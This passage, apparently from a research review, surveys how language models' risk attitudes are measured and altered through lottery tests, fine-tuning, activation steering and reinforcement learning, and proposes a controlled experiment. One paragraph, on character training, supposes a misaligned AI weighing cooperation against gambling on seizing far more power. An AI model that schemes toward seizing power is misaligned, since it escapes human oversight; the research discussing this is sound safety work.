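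Stating the odds in the prompt keeps mistaken beliefs out of the result. In more realistic tasks the model has to estimate the odds itself, so the auditor should ask for the estimate before the choice. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses this approach, fitting a curve that relates each model's decisions to how risky it judges the situation to be. The models became more cautious as perceived risk rose, but some were consistently bolder than others at the same perceived risk. The auditor could offer a trading agent a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, priced 2 cents above the agent's own stated probability. Buying it loses money on average by the agent's own estimate, so an agent that keeps buying is paying extra to take a risk, even if its forecasts are badly overconfident.

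### Wording, stakes and realistic tasks

Mikaelson and colleagues found that a model's attitude to risk can change with the size of the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid risk. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at the smaller scale and 24% at the larger. The small open models Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every scale tested. An auditor who tested a trading agent with small sums could therefore misjudge how it would handle a large portfolio.

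Irrelevant details also affected at least one model, Claude Opus 5. Its certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely moved under any of the changes. Some models also chose differently when the tokens belonged to someone else. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 for its own tokens and 7.76 for a human's.

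Newer models were closer to risk-neutral. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is as close to neutral as the test could measure. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the expected value and pick the larger number. Older models were also closer to neutral when the prompt made that calculation easier, for example by asking them to reason first. A lottery with stated odds may therefore measure arithmetic more than attitude to risk, and a model that looks neutral on it could still be risk-seeking in a task where the odds are hard to compute.

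Realistic tasks bring a different problem, because the amount stated in the prompt may not be what matters. In one scenario, a pension fund for teachers could earn a certain 6% a year or take an even chance of 12% or 2%. Claude Opus 5 noted that the gamble had the higher average, but chose the certain return because a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. That reasoning is sensible for a pension fund, and it is weak evidence of whether the model dislikes variance in reward. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so an auditor also has to report refusals.

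A simulated task with a running score avoids some of this ambiguity, provided the score is a simple sum of payoffs. If only first place counts, a player who is behind should gamble whatever its attitude to risk. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had models play a betting game and raised the compulsory bets, or blinds. Most models took fewer risks as the blinds rose. But higher blinds also change which hands are worth playing, so some of that caution may be good play. To separate the two, an auditor can simulate each action many times from the same position and pick out situations where the safe and risky actions have the same average score.

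### How fine-tuning shifts risk preferences

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared pre-trained models with several kinds of post-trained ones. On a 13-question survey from personal finance, all six models scored as average risk-takers. But the survey can't identify risk neutrality. One item offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. A risk-neutral agent would choose the last option, because its expected value of $5,000 is twice that of the next best, and would get the highest possible score for risk-taking.

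The paper's second test fitted a utility function to each model's choices between randomly generated pairs of lotteries. The best-fitting function predicted 94% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 70% for its pre-trained version, and 60% for a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. At 60%, the fit is too poor for the function to describe the model's attitude to risk. The paper's "RLHF-aligned" group appears to consist of this last model and a mathematics model, so comparisons with that group don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone the effect of noisy outcomes.

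Deliberate fine-tuning can make models risk-seeking. Wang, Li and Chen generated choices from a risk-seeking utility function and trained models on them with DPO. On new pairs of lotteries, the models then agreed with the target function 94–98% of the time. Putting up to 40 examples in the prompt had no such effect. On a separate questionnaire, the models trained on financial lotteries differed most in their attitude to financial risk and much less on health, recreation or ethics. If outcome training on trades has a similarly narrow effect, a test on medical decisions might miss it.

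In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained four models to be risk-averse. They reasoned that a misaligned but risk-averse AI might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating rather than gamble on seizing far more. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained the models to behave as if it were always in the prompt. They wanted the models to treat an even chance of $100 or nothing as worth about $38, so that a model would choose a sure $39 over the gamble but choose the gamble over a sure $37.

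With a target this precise, the researchers can distinguish the right amount of caution from too much. On questions in unfamiliar formats, the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. But the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. It would have scored perfectly on an audit that offered only reckless gambles. The tests near the point of indifference had 64 to 70 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points.

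Risk preferences can also change without any training. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles on $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, a random new gamble replaced the one it rejected, so the gambles it kept formed a map of its preferences. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that tracked this map. Adding that direction while the model ran made it choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made it choose them less often. A direction based on its certainty equivalents also worked, while one based on words for risk and safety had little effect. The test of how steering changed choices used only four gambles. Still, measuring the same direction in checkpoints before and after training might reveal a shift that a few lottery questions would miss.

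### Before and after reinforcement learning

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) come closest to testing how reinforcement learning affects risk attitude. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, they tested the open Olmo 3 models after each stage of post-training (supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). For each checkpoint they estimated a parameter σ, where 1 is risk-neutral and higher values mean more risk seeking. One version of the test stated the odds in the prompt, and the other listed past payoffs. The table shows σ before and after the reinforcement learning stage.

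| Model | Odds stated | Past payoffs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.88 → 0.88 | 1.50 → 1.25 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1.33 → 1.33 | 0.98 → 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1.33 → 1.33 | 0.96 → 0.95 |

Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of reinforcement learning. With past payoffs, σ fell in all three models, which if anything suggests less risk seeking, but one of the decreases was tiny.

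The test could easily have missed a change, because it used only three basic pairs of gambles. For an agent that takes the stated odds at face value and always picks the option it values more, every σ between 0.73 and 1.24 leads to the same three choices, so the agent could shift from clearly risk-averse to clearly risk-seeking without changing any answer. The 324 questions per model were all variations on these three pairs, made by rephrasing them, reversing their order and turning gains into losses.

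The Olmo results also come from training with rewards for checkable answers, where a correct response earns the same reward every time. None of these studies measures the same model's risk attitude before and after training on outcomes that depend partly on luck. Measuring this in trading agents would mean saving the checkpoint from before the first profit-based update, then giving it and the trained model the same gambles.

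### An experiment that would separate the causes

A small controlled experiment could test for both overconfidence and risk seeking. Every run would start from the same model. The score could depend on a single outcome, the average of 25 independent outcomes, or the exact expected value, which serves as the noise-free control. Each kind of score would be tested with and without dividing the update by the group's standard deviation. Each of the six combinations would need several runs with different random seeds.

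For forecasting, the events should come from a simulator with known probabilities, such as one that describes in words the categories in Bereket and Leskovec's artificial data. The exact label is then the true probability, and the researcher can compare each forecast with it, which avoids the sampling error of testing on real events. Averaging uses 25 times as many outcomes as training on single outcomes, so another version should train on single outcomes from 25 times as many questions. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result when all versions use the Brier score.

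| Versions that become overconfident | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Single outcomes with the division only | The division treats "yes" and "no" outcomes differently |
| Single outcomes with and without the division | Too few independent outcomes, or memorized ones |
| All versions with the division, including the control | The division does harm even without outcome noise |
| All six | The starting model, the prompt or another part of training |
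| None | Neither noise nor the division matters much in this setup |

If the second explanation is right, the fault will shrink with 25 times as many questions. If it doesn't, the researcher should look for another cause in the single-outcome runs, such as a bug in how the program records results.

The test of risk attitude would have separate copies of the model choose between a sure 30 and the three gambles in the earlier table, with an independent draw for every rollout. In the control, every choice earns exactly 30, so the reward favors no choice and any shift must come from something else. With single payoffs and no division, the reward also favors no choice on average, but individual runs can drift.

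Dividing by the standard deviation should make the models' learned preferences depend on each gamble's skew. If eight of 16 rollouts gamble, the average advantage of gambling over playing safe after the division is about −0.27 for the gamble with a rare large gain, +0.27 for the one with a rare large loss, and zero for the symmetric one. If the models learn to take the gamble with the rare loss and avoid the one with the rare gain, the division is probably the cause. If they come to prefer all three gambles, the division can't be the whole explanation.

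The number of runs matters because random drift can look like a preference. If each run were equally likely to drift toward gambling or safety, five runs would all drift the same way one time in 16, and ten runs would do so one time in 512.

Researchers should run both tests on every model, whatever task it was trained on. If a model trained only to forecast starts accepting more bets, for example, they can offer it the same bets again with the true odds in the prompt. If the extra betting stops, the model was acting on inflated probabilities. If it continues, training has changed the model's attitude to risk.
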